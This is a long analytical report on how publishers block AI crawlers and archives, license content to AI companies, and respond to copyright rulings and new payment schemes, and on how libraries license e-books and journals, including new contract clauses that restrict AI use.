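Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. They may have regretted the lost visits, or they may have signed licensing deals that gave them a reason to let the buyer's crawler in. In Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, Reuters reports that its default block has not reduced its traffic and has lowered the cost of serving bots. This is one company's account of its own decision, and Reuters still admits the crawlers it has approved.

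Besides blocking crawlers, the publishers added interactive elements and advertising technology. Meanwhile, the number of article sections on a page fell by about 31 percent relative to retailers, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Publishers that added more images of one adaptable type had somewhat better traffic trends, but it isn't clear which caused which.

The editorial share of publishers' job postings rose partly because postings for other jobs fell faster.

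### Are the better sources leaving first?

Reputable news sites ask AI crawlers to stay out far more often than misinformation sites do, which at first sight matches what Peyronnet's model predicts.

The simpler explanation that sites refuse crawlers when their text earns them money fits just as well. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt files at 38 percent of the 100 largest sources of training text, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample of sites. The large sources were also much more likely to have paywalls (32 percent compared with 1.6 percent) and advertisements (55 percent compared with 5 percent). Forums and social media sites, whose content is mostly unverified, were also among the main sources of new restrictions. Fewer than 10 percent of the top retailers in Zhao and Berman's data barred AI crawlers, presumably because retailers make their money from goods rather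 than product descriptions.

Among large news publishers, a site's quality is a poor predictor of whether it blocks AI crawlers. The New York Post and the American edition of The Sun, both tabloids, were among the 24 sites that blocked them. Politico and The Independent admitted all 11 crawlers that BuzzStream checked, but so did GB News and the Drudge Report. A better test would compare news sites rated "high" for factual accuracy with those rated "very high", since both groups have journalism to protect. The dataset that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues published should make this possible.

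The timing is evidence against the lost-income route. Half of the reputable sites had blocked an AI crawler by January 2024, four months before Google released AI Overviews, while large publishers' visits from search were still steady. Zhao and Berman also found that sites weren't more likely to block in the week after their traffic dropped. Most publishers therefore seem to have blocked before they lost many search visits. They may have expected losses, objected to unpaid use of their work, or wanted a stronger position in licensing talks. In Peyronnet's model, they were betting on a higher *w*, the income available to a publisher that closes.

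Blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt is also easy to reverse. A site's owner can delete the line in a minute, and readers won't have noticed it was there.

### When archives are shut out too

People lose something when a site blocks an archive's crawler. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps dated copies of web pages that anyone can read through its Wayback Machine. Publishers fear that AI companies will take from the archive what they can't take from the publishers' own sites. The New York Times says it bars the archive because the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its work, including to AI companies, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The archive can also give people a free way to read articles that the newspaper charges for.

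By May 2026, Deck and Tameez had found 382 news sites that barred at least one crawler associated with the archive, up from 241 in January. Of these, 342 were local, and many belonged to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States. The increase is partly due to a wider search, since the reporters checked more sites and more crawler names the second time. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, says one of the names they counted isn't in use. The count of 23 major news sites in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) is based on another name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. These figures measure how many publishers want to keep the archive out, but some of those publishers may not be succeeding.

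The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the bulk-access system and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages. This preserves a copy for the historical record, but ordinary readers can't easily reach it.

It is unclear how much blocking the Wayback Machine protects publishers. None has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from there, and the Internet Archive, which runs it, says it limits bulk downloading. But a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

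Blocking the Internet Archive hurts people who need old pages. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering parts of New York State with little local news, relies on archived stories from newspapers that have closed or barely function. When such a paper's website disappears, the archive may hold the only public copy. An independent copy also lets readers see whether a newspaper has quietly changed a story. The archive and two journalism organisations plan to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027, according to Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive*. That could save many articles, but a publisher that holds the only copy can still alter it, charge for it or lose it.

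Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites barring Common Crawl's crawler rose from 4.8 percent in September 2023 to 48 percent in May 2025. Publishers object because AI companies use Common Crawl's collection heavily, but more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it too. The blocking also suggests that counts of machine-generated text based on Common Crawl leave out many careful publishers. Studies of blocking by Longpre and colleagues, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, and Zhao and Berman all used the Internet Archive's copies to see how websites had changed, so each publisher that blocks the archive makes such research harder to repeat.

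## What do AI companies buy from publishers, and who gets paid?

Publishers that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 gave up some reach in the hope that AI companies would pay for access. Prices so far suggest that buyers pay at least as much for quantity and for protection from lawsuits as they do for quality, although Peyronnet's model assumes that they pay more for better work.

### What a licence covers

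A licensing deal can permit training, retrieval or the display of summaries and excerpts. It may cover an archive, a live feed of new articles, or both. An archive suits training because a developer can copy it once, while retrieval is better served by a live feed because yesterday's article about a rail strike may be wrong today. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a contract that lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts from the New York Times in real time, for instance through its voice assistant Alexa, and train its models on the newspaper's content.

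Most contracts whose terms are public run for two to five years, and few are exclusive. One company's use of a text doesn't prevent another from using it, so News Corp could license its newspapers to OpenAI and then to Meta. A buyer who wanted exclusive rights would have to compensate the publisher for all the sales it gave up to other buyers.

When a retrieval licence lapses, the chatbot loses access to the articles, so the publisher can charge for them again. But the buyer's existing models keep whatever they learned after a training licence lapses, so a publisher with an old archive and little new material may get only one good sale.

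### Deals with a known price

AI companies and publishers keep most of their contracts confidential, so the figures below come from press reports or from what companies have told investors and authors. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the figure for News Corp and Meta, and takes the two Indian estimates from the trade site E4m. The figure for News Corp and OpenAI comes from *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), an interview with Rob Kelly, who keeps a log of such deals.

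| Seller | Buyer | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Press report |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Press report |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Press report |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Press report |
| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI | About $5 million a year | Press estimate |
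| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year | Press estimate |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft and others | Over $75 million in 2024 | Parent company |
| Wiley | Several AI developers | $23 million in fiscal 2024, $40 million in fiscal 2025 | Company accounts |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | Offer to authors |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | Press report |

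Reddit earns more from Google in a year than News Corp can earn from Meta, even though no accountable editor checks Reddit's posts. AI companies evidently value Reddit's enormous, constantly growing supply of conversation on almost every subject. They may value fact-checking too, but its value can't be separated out from these prices. If payments depend on volume, licensing gives owners of large collections a reason to restrict access to them, whether or not the material is reliable.

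AI companies' payments are small compared with publishers' other income. News Corp's two deals bring in at most about $100 million a year, while the company takes in roughly $8.5 billion. Kelly argues that profit is the better comparison, because selling an existing archive again costs almost nothing. At about $50 million a year, the OpenAI deal alone could bring in more profit than most of News Corp's publications.

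That reasoning holds only if the deal doesn't help the buyer take the publisher's readers. A chatbot with a licensed feed can answer more of the questions that might have led someone to subscribe. In the Cloudflare report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear consider licensing unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost from referrals and advertising. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells tools for licensing content, so it has little reason to understate what licensing can earn.

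### From training to answers

Kelly has logged 99 deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted roughly 40 to 50 percent as focused mainly on training, and retrieval was catching up.

These two figures measure different things, so the change is probably smaller than it looks. A deal can include training without emphasising it, as the contract between the Times and Amazon may. A better measure of the shift would be the share of each year's new contracts that grant any training rights.

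Kelly also uses a broad definition of a deal. The log includes a $100 million agreement between the New York Times and Google, which the press reported in 2023 mainly as a deal about distribution, subscriptions and marketing tools. It also includes Yelp, a customer review site. Tobitt, who tracks news publishers for Press Gazette, counts one AI licensing agreement for the Times, with Amazon. Weiss and colleagues report more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023.

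Press Gazette's recent entries are consistent with a move towards retrieval but don't prove it. For example, Meta is paying to use News Corp's content in its AI products, but that description could cover several uses.

Deals in scholarly publishing, which the research organisation Ithaka S+R follows in its *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, show a different pattern. The early ones, including those of Taylor & Francis and Wiley, licensed books and journals mainly for training. A textbook on organic chemistry stays useful for years, so a developer gains a lot by training on it once. Scholarly publishers have since begun to license their content for retrieval as well.

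Some publishers want AI companies to send them customers as well as pay them. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote. Kelly expects the New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with ChatGPT's answers offering its subscriptions, games and recipes for sale. A newspaper paid this way would have less reason to keep its articles from the chatbot, but its reasons for keeping them behind a paywall would be just as strong.

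### What the courts let a buyer have for free

American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. If training counts as fair use, a developer needs a lawful copy of a text but not a licence to train on it.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on whether training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by three authors, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its Claude model on books and to scan print books it had bought. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them, and Alsup refused to excuse that. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for some 480,000 books, before legal fees.

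In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Neither judge accepted lost training fees as a harm in itself. Chhabria called that argument circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles the author to charge one.

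That February, a Delaware court had instead rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. Ross appealed. Editors had written and checked the summaries, so this case concerns verified knowledge more directly than the cases about novels. But it involved a direct competitor and a system that generated no text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots.

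Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement released the company from claims about past copying but gave it no licence for future training, and it doesn't bind other courts. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy a second-hand book for $10, scan it and train on it, whereas Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 per title. The higher price may be worth paying to avoid a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome, particularly for a company that wants thousands of clean digital copies quickly.

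Rulings like Alsup's give publishers a reason to restrict access to their pages. If anyone who can lawfully reach a page may train on it, a publisher can charge for training only by making the page harder to reach. A publisher with an enforceable right to payment could leave the page open to readers and bill the AI company. European Union law comes closer to this, because it allows commercial text mining unless the owner reserves the right, for example in a machine-readable notice. Stronger copyright could therefore keep more pages free to read, although AI companies would pay more to use them.

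The law on retrieval is less settled. In November 2025, a New York judge let publishers pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere infringed copyright even where they didn't repeat an article word for word. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a chatbot can report an election result without a licence. The New York Times's case against OpenAI, which began in December 2023, had not reached trial by October 2026.

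A licence loses much of its value if a reseller offers the same articles for less, so publishers also have to stop AI companies getting the text from somebody else. News Corp is suing the browser company Brave, accusing it of copying News Corp's articles and selling them to AI companies. Reddit accuses Perplexity of obtaining its posts through outside data collectors, and a judge has found it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get past access controls.

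OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits. A lawsuit can be part of negotiating a deal, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit by signing an agreement. In such a deal, OpenAI pays partly to end the case, which a small publisher without lawyers can't offer.

### Blocking by default

Publishers can charge for access only if they can refuse it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web, began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025.

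A year later Cloudflare announced a broader plan. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sorted AI crawlers into three kinds: search, training and agents, which are programs that fetch a page at a person's request. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would by default admit search crawlers and block the other two kinds on pages with advertisements. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the defaults would apply to new sites and to free customers who hadn't changed their settings. A crawler used for both search and training would have to meet the stricter rule. Google's main crawler does both, so any site that blocked training would also have blocked that crawler and risked disappearing from Google's search results.

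Cloudflare dropped the part of its plan that would have blocked Googlebot from sites that refuse AI training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the setting that took effect instead, called Disallow AI Training. The setting blocks the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It lets in the combined search and training crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, and uses a line in robots.txt to ask those companies not to train on the pages. Microsoft plans to support this line from early 2027. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites funded by advertising now disallow training by default.

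The arrangement treats AI companies unequally, because OpenAI can't get the page but Google gets it and promises not to misuse it. A site can block all these crawlers, but then it won't be found through the three companies' search engines. About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block crawlers that collect training data, and fewer than 1 percent block those used for search.

The new default also does little for publishers that are losing visits to AI answers. It blocks AI training, which American judges have partly allowed, but admits search crawlers. Cloudflare defines these as crawlers that index pages to answer questions about them later, which includes those that supply AI answers. Lee and Becker say site owners should expect visitors or fair payment in return. Owners can add a line to robots.txt asking for excerpts and links instead of full summaries, but this too is only a request.

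### Paying by the crawl or by the answer

Cloudflare launched a payment system called Pay Per Crawl alongside its first default block in July 2025. PPC Land and Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describe how it worked:

1. A site owner set one price per fetch for the whole site, and chose which crawlers to admit free, charge or block.
2. When a crawler asked for a page without offering to pay, the server replied with the web's little-used error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
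3. The crawler could repeat the request with a message accepting the price. Cloudflare then delivered the page and confirmed the charge.
4. Cloudflare billed the AI company and passed the money to the site owner.

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) covers a guide from Prebid, an advertising technology group, in which payments range from a tenth of a cent per page to $50 million a year for a direct deal. At the lowest rate, a publisher earns $1 for a thousand AI fetches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a thousand views by people earn $9 to $31 in display advertising. At a tenth of a cent per fetch, a newspaper would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match the $50 million News Corp can earn from Meta.

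The number of times a page is fetched is also a poor measure of its value to an AI company. In *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 Cloudflare announcement, Conroy points out that an AI company may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single fetch, while crawlers may visit another page every day without it ever contributing to an answer. More than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

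Cloudflare is trying to reduce that waste by telling crawlers when pages change. Its chief executive says in Southern (2026), *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, that OpenAI was paying for these hints by November. Reducing repeat visits to unchanged pages saves publishers money on servers, but it would also reduce the income of anyone who charged per fetch. If all those visits stopped, that income would fall by about half.

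Under the replacement, Pay Per Use, publishers earn money when their work contributes to an answer. Conroy names two trial partners. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays when a publisher's content appears in its results. You.com lets an AI agent buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. The AI company reports each use and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which announced a public test on 30 September.

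Paying publishers for each use of their work in an answer is better than paying per fetch, but harder to check. Cloudflare can count fetches because they pass through its network, but it can't see which of 40 retrieved pages shaped an answer, so publishers depend on the AI company's report. The company would also have to decide what counts as a use, for example whether to count a long investigation that a model read to check one date but never cited.

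Conroy calls the trials with Ceramic.ai and You.com an experiment, and Cloudflare gave no prices for them. Neither Ceramic.ai nor You.com runs a leading chatbot. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) describes a separate tool that lets American sellers charge AI agents for data and software services. The tool's first users include Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, after designing it with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and People Inc. Publishers list their content and set the terms, AI developers license what they need to answer questions, and Microsoft measures use so that publishers can charge for it. Microsoft's assistant Copilot was the first buyer. Microsoft presented the marketplace as open to publishers of every size, but published no payout figures at the launch. *Google's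 AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) finds that Google's pilot and the Cloudflare and Microsoft schemes differ in how they pay, what content owners control and what the companies report.

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is an open standard that a group of web publishers and technologists launched in September 2025. A site adds a line to its robots.txt that points to a file of terms. The file states which uses the site allows and what it requires in return, such as credit, a subscription, or a fee per crawl or per answer. A crawler that accepts the terms can obtain a digital token, and the site's network provider can block crawlers without one. An associated collective offers to negotiate for its members and distribute the royalties, as music rights societies do for songwriters. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by December 2025, but no leading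 AI company had committed to pay when it launched.

A price list has no effect if AI companies ignore it, and revenue-sharing schemes pay publishers only if there is revenue to share. ProRata, a start-up, promised publishers half the income from its AI search service but, as far as Kelly knows, hasn't paid them yet. Most of the payments that outsiders can verify went to large sellers such as Wiley, which report them to investors.

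### Do the same companies control the new market?

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that publishers are becoming dependent on the companies that took away their readers. AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites, so publishers look for licensing income, much of which will pass through systems that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare run. The essay calls this a double bind and compares it with online advertising, where independent firms served publishers before Google came to dominate.

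The start-ups that help publishers charge AI companies may not free publishers from dependence on large technology companies. Most of these start-ups rely on venture capital, and a large technology company could buy them. The essay also warns that early prices and commission rates will be hard to change once everyone is used to them. Its author wrote the underlying report with a colleague at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Google and Microsoft, which the essay criticizes, donate to Brookings.

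The strongest evidence for the double bind is Google's position in search. Cloudflare attributes about 88 percent of referral traffic to Google, and Cloudflare's retreat over Google's crawler suggests that few publishers could manage without that traffic. The market for direct deals looks more competitive. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon are the buyers in most news deals whose value is public, and none of them controlled the search visits that publishers used to depend on.

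Publishers have responded partly by organising. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. More than 40 new members, including the New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic, had joined by October. SPUR wants common standards for AI licences, which Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the New York Times, said should be protections "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". SPUR doesn't yet pay anyone, and its best-known members are the publishers most able to negotiate alone.

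Some publishers also see the new intermediaries as allies. Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., has credited Cloudflare's blocking with getting AI companies to negotiate. Weiss and colleagues make the same claim about their customers in general, but don't compare them with similar publishers that didn't block.

Brookings proposes that governments set some of the terms, through compulsory disclosure, collective bargaining or a statutory licence with fixed rates. It cites Australia and Canada as evidence that lawmakers can make technology companies bargain with news publishers. But after Canada passed its law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, although Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. An AI company could likewise stop using a country's newspapers to avoid paying. A statutory licence for training would avoid that problem if developers had to pay for text they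 had already used.

### Who is left out?

According to the Brookings essay, local newspapers, indigenous media, small specialist outlets and publishers in languages other than English are "effectively absent" from licensing. But size seems to matter more than language. Folha, which publishes in Portuguese, has agreements with both OpenAI and Google, and the publisher of the Times of India also owns newspapers in Hindi and other Indian languages. Both are very large publishers in their own countries. Small-town papers in any language get nothing from licensing, even when they are the only source for local news such as school board decisions.

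Medium-sized publishers may be in the worst position to negotiate. Kelly observes that big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to discover them, while those in between have neither advantage. More than 30 such publishers, which own 400 American local newspapers between them, have jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A win or a settlement could bring them money that no buyer has offered, though the Anthropic case suggests the payment might cover only past copying.

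Contracts haven't protected publishers from losing visits. At first, publishers with direct deals got far more clicks from AI tools than those without. By the end of 2025, that advantage had almost disappeared, according to Brookings, as click rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Publishers without deals still had lower rates.

Payment to a publisher may never reach the people who wrote the text. Taylor & Francis signed its agreement with Microsoft without asking individual authors, some of whom learned of it from the news. Researchers usually give a journal the rights to their articles and receive no royalties. Book authors get a share, but it can be tiny. Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors to expect less than $100 per title. HarperCollins asked each author's permission and offered $2,500, half of what Microsoft paid. The French newspaper Le Monde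 promised journalists a quarter of its income from OpenAI. The AI company gets much the same text in every case, so these differences come from contracts and bargaining.

The Anthropic settlement also left out many writers. It covered only books registered with the United States Copyright Office in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published works. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default.

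Volunteers have the weakest claim to payment. Reddit told investors in 2024 that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total, and the people who wrote the posts received none of it. When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI that May, some contributors tried to delete or deface their answers. The company restored the text and suspended several accounts. Contributors had agreed to a licence that allows reuse with credit, so their complaint was mostly about who profits. Wikipedia's volunteers aren't paid either, although the Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies a faster data service.

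Who gets paid affects the supply of knowledge. If a forum's owner keeps the payment, programmers have no new reason to answer questions there. A payment to Wiley may keep a journal running, but it does little for the researchers who review papers unpaid.

### What would the text have cost to write?

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what the developers of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 would have had to pay people to write their training text from scratch. Even at very low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

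A rough calculation shows why the figure is so large. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. Paying people $4 an hour to write that many words, at 1,000 words an hour, would cost about $45 billion. That is around 260 times the computing cost of training the largest of these models, which Stanford University's AI Index put at about $170 million.

The known yearly payments in the table above add up to roughly $320 million, assuming every deal is running at once and Taylor & Francis and Wiley repeat their best reported years. That is less than 1 percent of $45 billion, and it comes from several buyers. The Anthropic settlement equaled almost five years of these payments.

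Some books, however, have earned more per word than the low-wage estimate. A payment of $3,000 for an 80,000-word book is nearly 4 cents a word, and HarperCollins's price is about 6 cents. Both are still far below the cost of writing a serious work of history, which may take years. But these prices suggest that the shortfall comes mostly from the trillions of words that nobody pays for.

Kandpal and Raffel treat the cost of producing the text as money that developers owe. Their estimate is a useful measure of how much human work went into the models, but a poor guide to a fair price. Most of the writers wrote for other reasons, and readers may have already paid them. Training doesn't use up a text, and removing one newspaper from 11 trillion words would hardly change the model. A price based on what each source adds could therefore be close to zero for almost every source, even though the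 collection as a whole is indispensable. This is one argument for collective licensing, in which sellers bargain together over the value of the whole collection.

Production cost matters more for text that nobody has written yet. If a local reporter costs a newspaper $60,000 a year and writes 200 stories, each story costs $300. At a tenth of a cent per fetch, AI companies would have to pay for 300,000 fetches of each story to cover that cost.

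## What do libraries now pay for, and what may their readers do with it?

Libraries buy much of the verified knowledge that publishers sell and let people read it for free. A student who cannot afford a chemistry journal can read it on campus, and anyone with a library card can borrow a $30 biography. A paywall therefore shuts out fewer people than one would expect from its price, as long as libraries can pay and their contracts let readers use what they find.

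### From owning copies to renting access

A library that buys a printed book owns the copy. *The Anti-Ownership Ebook Economy*, from NYU's Engelberg Center, explains that under the American first-sale doctrine, a publisher earns money from the first sale of a copy and has no control over it afterwards. The library can lend the book, sell it or keep it indefinitely without the publisher's permission.

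Publishers license e-books to libraries instead of selling them, so a library gets only what the contract grants. Publishers set the terms and can decline to supply public libraries at all, according to Fairfax County's *How are Digital Books Different from Physical Books*. In *How Licensing Compromised the Library*, Perzanowski (2026) argues that the shift to licensing has contributed to many problems usually discussed separately, such as rising costs, unstable collections and threats to readers' privacy. Outside companies can edit or delete a licensed e-book and monitor who reads it, which they can't do with a book on a shelf. Libraries also face book bans and a general decline in reading, which Perzanowski doesn't blame on licensing.

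The most common e-book licence is metered, meaning it expires after a set time or number of loans. In 2018 libraries could still buy many e-books on perpetual licences. The five largest publishers have since switched to offering only metered licences, according to infoDOCKET's *Ebook Availability, Licensing, and Pricing in Canada and the U.S* (2025). Penguin Random House and Hachette did so in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused their switch.

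Most metered licences also allow only one reader at a time, so readers have to queue for an e-book as they would for a printed copy, even though many people could read the same file at once. Drabinski (2026) reports in *Profit-Seeking E-Book Companies Are Squeezing Public Libraries With Rising Rates* that the waiting list for a popular book can exceed 50 people in Gladwin County, a rural part of Michigan. With ten licences and three-week loans, the fiftieth person in such a queue could wait 15 weeks.

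According to an article from the State Bar of Michigan, publishers reply that e-books need a different business model because digital copies don't wear out and cost almost nothing to distribute. They also fear losing sales. *Messaging the E-books Crisis* (Ottenfeld, 2026), a campaign guide for members of the Urban Libraries Council, quotes the head of the Authors Guild as saying that the wait is the only inconvenience left in borrowing an e-book.

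The strength of this argument depends on how many loans replace a purchase. The Urban Libraries Council's *The E-Book Pricing Crisis* (2026) reports that the average consumer pays $13 for an e-book, while a library typically pays $55 or more for a two-year licence. A library that lends an e-book 26 times on a $55 licence pays about $2.12 a loan. At that rate, leaving aside what distributors and retailers keep, the publisher loses money if more than about one loan in six replaces a $13 purchase. Nobody has the data to tell whether that many do, as a distributor of independent publishers' books admits in Ottenfeld's guide.

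### One thriller over seven years

The King County Library System, which serves the area around Seattle, pays $60 to license Nora Roberts's *The Final Target* as an e-book. The hardcover has a list price of $30, and Ottenfeld notes that the library gets a hardcover at that price for $16.20 from its wholesaler. A printed book lasts seven years on average in another Washington State system, Whatcom County, according to ReadersFirst's *Publisher Price Watch Methodology*. If the e-book licence lasts two years and its price doesn't change, the comparison looks like this:

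| Years the library offers the book | Licences needed | Cost of e-book | Cost of print copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $60 | $16.20 |
| 4 | 2 | $120 | $16.20 |
| 7 | 4 | $240 | $16.20 |

Over seven years the e-book costs almost 15 times as much as the hardcover. Few libraries would renew a thriller three times, because demand fades. But a library that lets the licence lapse after two years has still paid 3.7 times the price of the hardcover, and it can no longer lend the e-book.

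The table also leaves out the cost of handling print books, which staff have to process, shelve, fetch for people who reserve them and chase when they are late. If each format is lent eight times a year, the e-book costs about $4 more per loan over seven years. A library that spends $4 more on handling each print loan than each e-book loan would therefore spend about the same on either format.

Public libraries' spending on e-books has risen quickly, mostly because people borrow more of them. The Urban Libraries Council's members spent $1.54 per resident in 2019 and $2.72 in 2024, a rise of 77 percent. Their electronic lending grew by 58 percent. If the two figures cover the same years, spending per loan rose by about 12 percent, while American consumer prices rose by about 23 percent. Longer queues may partly explain why spending per loan rose more slowly than prices, since a licence that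 is always in use spreads its cost over more loans.

Many urban libraries now spend half or more of their collections budgets on digital material. Most of the titles in these disputes are popular novels, which aren't verified knowledge, but libraries pay for them from the same budget as reference works and serious non-fiction. Librarians quoted by Ottenfeld say they spend an average of a third of their digital budgets on renewing licences for popular works.

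Some libraries are dropping services they can't afford. *Rochester Public Library to eliminate Hoopla, citing budget costs* (Singleton, 2026) reports that Rochester, New York, ended city residents' access to Hoopla on 1 July. Hoopla charges the library for each loan, so the library pays more as use grows. *Salina Public Library transitions from Hoopla to Sunflower eLibrary (Libby)* (Salina Post, 2026) reports that the library in Salina, Kansas, dropped Hoopla on 30 November but is moving most of the money to an e-book collection shared by libraries across the state. The library expects its readers to get more copies of popular books for the same money, though they will have to wait for them.

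Perzanowski considers two possible remedies, controlled digital lending and state legislation. In controlled digital lending, a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one person at a time while keeping the printed copy off the shelf. A federal appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive's version of this in 2024. Federal courts have been hostile to state legislation too, and in 2022 one struck down a Maryland law that required publishers to license e-books to libraries on reasonable terms. Newer bills, such as those in New Jersey and Rhode Island, are meant to improve libraries' bargaining position.

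### Journals by the bundle

University libraries rent most of their journals in bundles called big deals. The library pays one price for hundreds or thousands of a publisher's journals, much less than the individual subscriptions would cost together. Leaving is hard because a library that needs only a quarter of the titles may find that buying them singly costs nearly as much as the bundle. Bundles also lead libraries to spend their budgets on a handful of publishers and on journals they don't need, according to a report by COMMUNIA, a European group that campaigns for broader public rights in copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Unfair licensing practices* (2025) summarises the report.

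Research libraries in the United States and Canada spend $1.7 billion a year on content, at least three-quarters of it on licensed digital material, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *Transparency Should Be a Core Operating Principle of Research Libraries*. Journal prices keep rising. EBSCO (2025), which manages subscriptions for libraries, forecast increases of 3.5 to 5.5 percent for 2026, before changes in exchange rates. In its survey, the trade magazine Library Journal forecast 5.5 to 6.5 percent, according to the National Diet Library's *Library Journal誌、学術雑誌の価格動向調査結果(2025年版)を発表* (2025).

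If journal prices rise by 3.5 percent a year, they will be 19 percent higher in five years, and a library with a flat budget could afford only 84 percent of the journals it takes now. At 6.5 percent a year, prices will be 37 percent higher, and the library could afford only 73 percent. But many budgets are shrinking. LibLime's *Selling AI to Libraries* reports that in a 2025 survey by the information company Clarivate, half of the North American respondents expected cuts to their collections because of funding and geopolitical pressures.

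Libraries have been leaving journal bundles for more than a decade. *Exit Interviews*, a series by the open-access advocacy group SPARC, covers several that left. Montana State left Elsevier's bundle in 2023, Colorado State left it in 2024, and Emory left Wiley's in 2024 and Elsevier's in 2025. MIT has had no contract with Elsevier since 2020. The Université de Montréal left several bundles in 2014 and 2015 and later resubscribed at a much lower price, so leaving can be a way to bargain. SPARC collects these accounts to help other libraries leave bundles, so they can't show how common cancellations are.

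These figures weaken the idea that customers will pay for verified knowledge if it moves behind paywalls. Universities want the journals as much as ever, but some can no longer afford all of them, and AI didn't cause this.

### What the AI clauses forbid

AI has had a more direct effect on what readers may do with material their library has paid for. European librarians told COMMUNIA that since 2023, publishers have pushed for terms that forbid readers to use e-books and e-journals with AI systems. Some have also begun to insist on banning text and data mining, in which a program analyses thousands of documents to find patterns. The librarians spoke anonymously at a meeting organised by a campaigning group, so they may not be typical, but COMMUNIA also collected clauses from contracts.

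One of these clauses bars any AI application that analyses, enriches or summarises the database's contents, and also bars browsers with a built-in AI assistant. Several popular browsers now include one, so a doctoral student could break the contract by opening an article in one of them.

American universities have received similar proposals. Rosenberger, in *UNC Libraries still negotiating with publishers over AI contract language*, describes months of talks in which Elsevier and Springer wanted the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill to accept a near-total ban on both training AI systems and pasting text into a chatbot. Anne Gilliland, who handled scholarly communication for the library, said the publishers showed some willingness to be more lenient about uses that didn't train a model. Her main objection was that the library can't see what happens to an article after somebody downloads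 it, so it can't promise that no student will ask ChatGPT to explain a paragraph.

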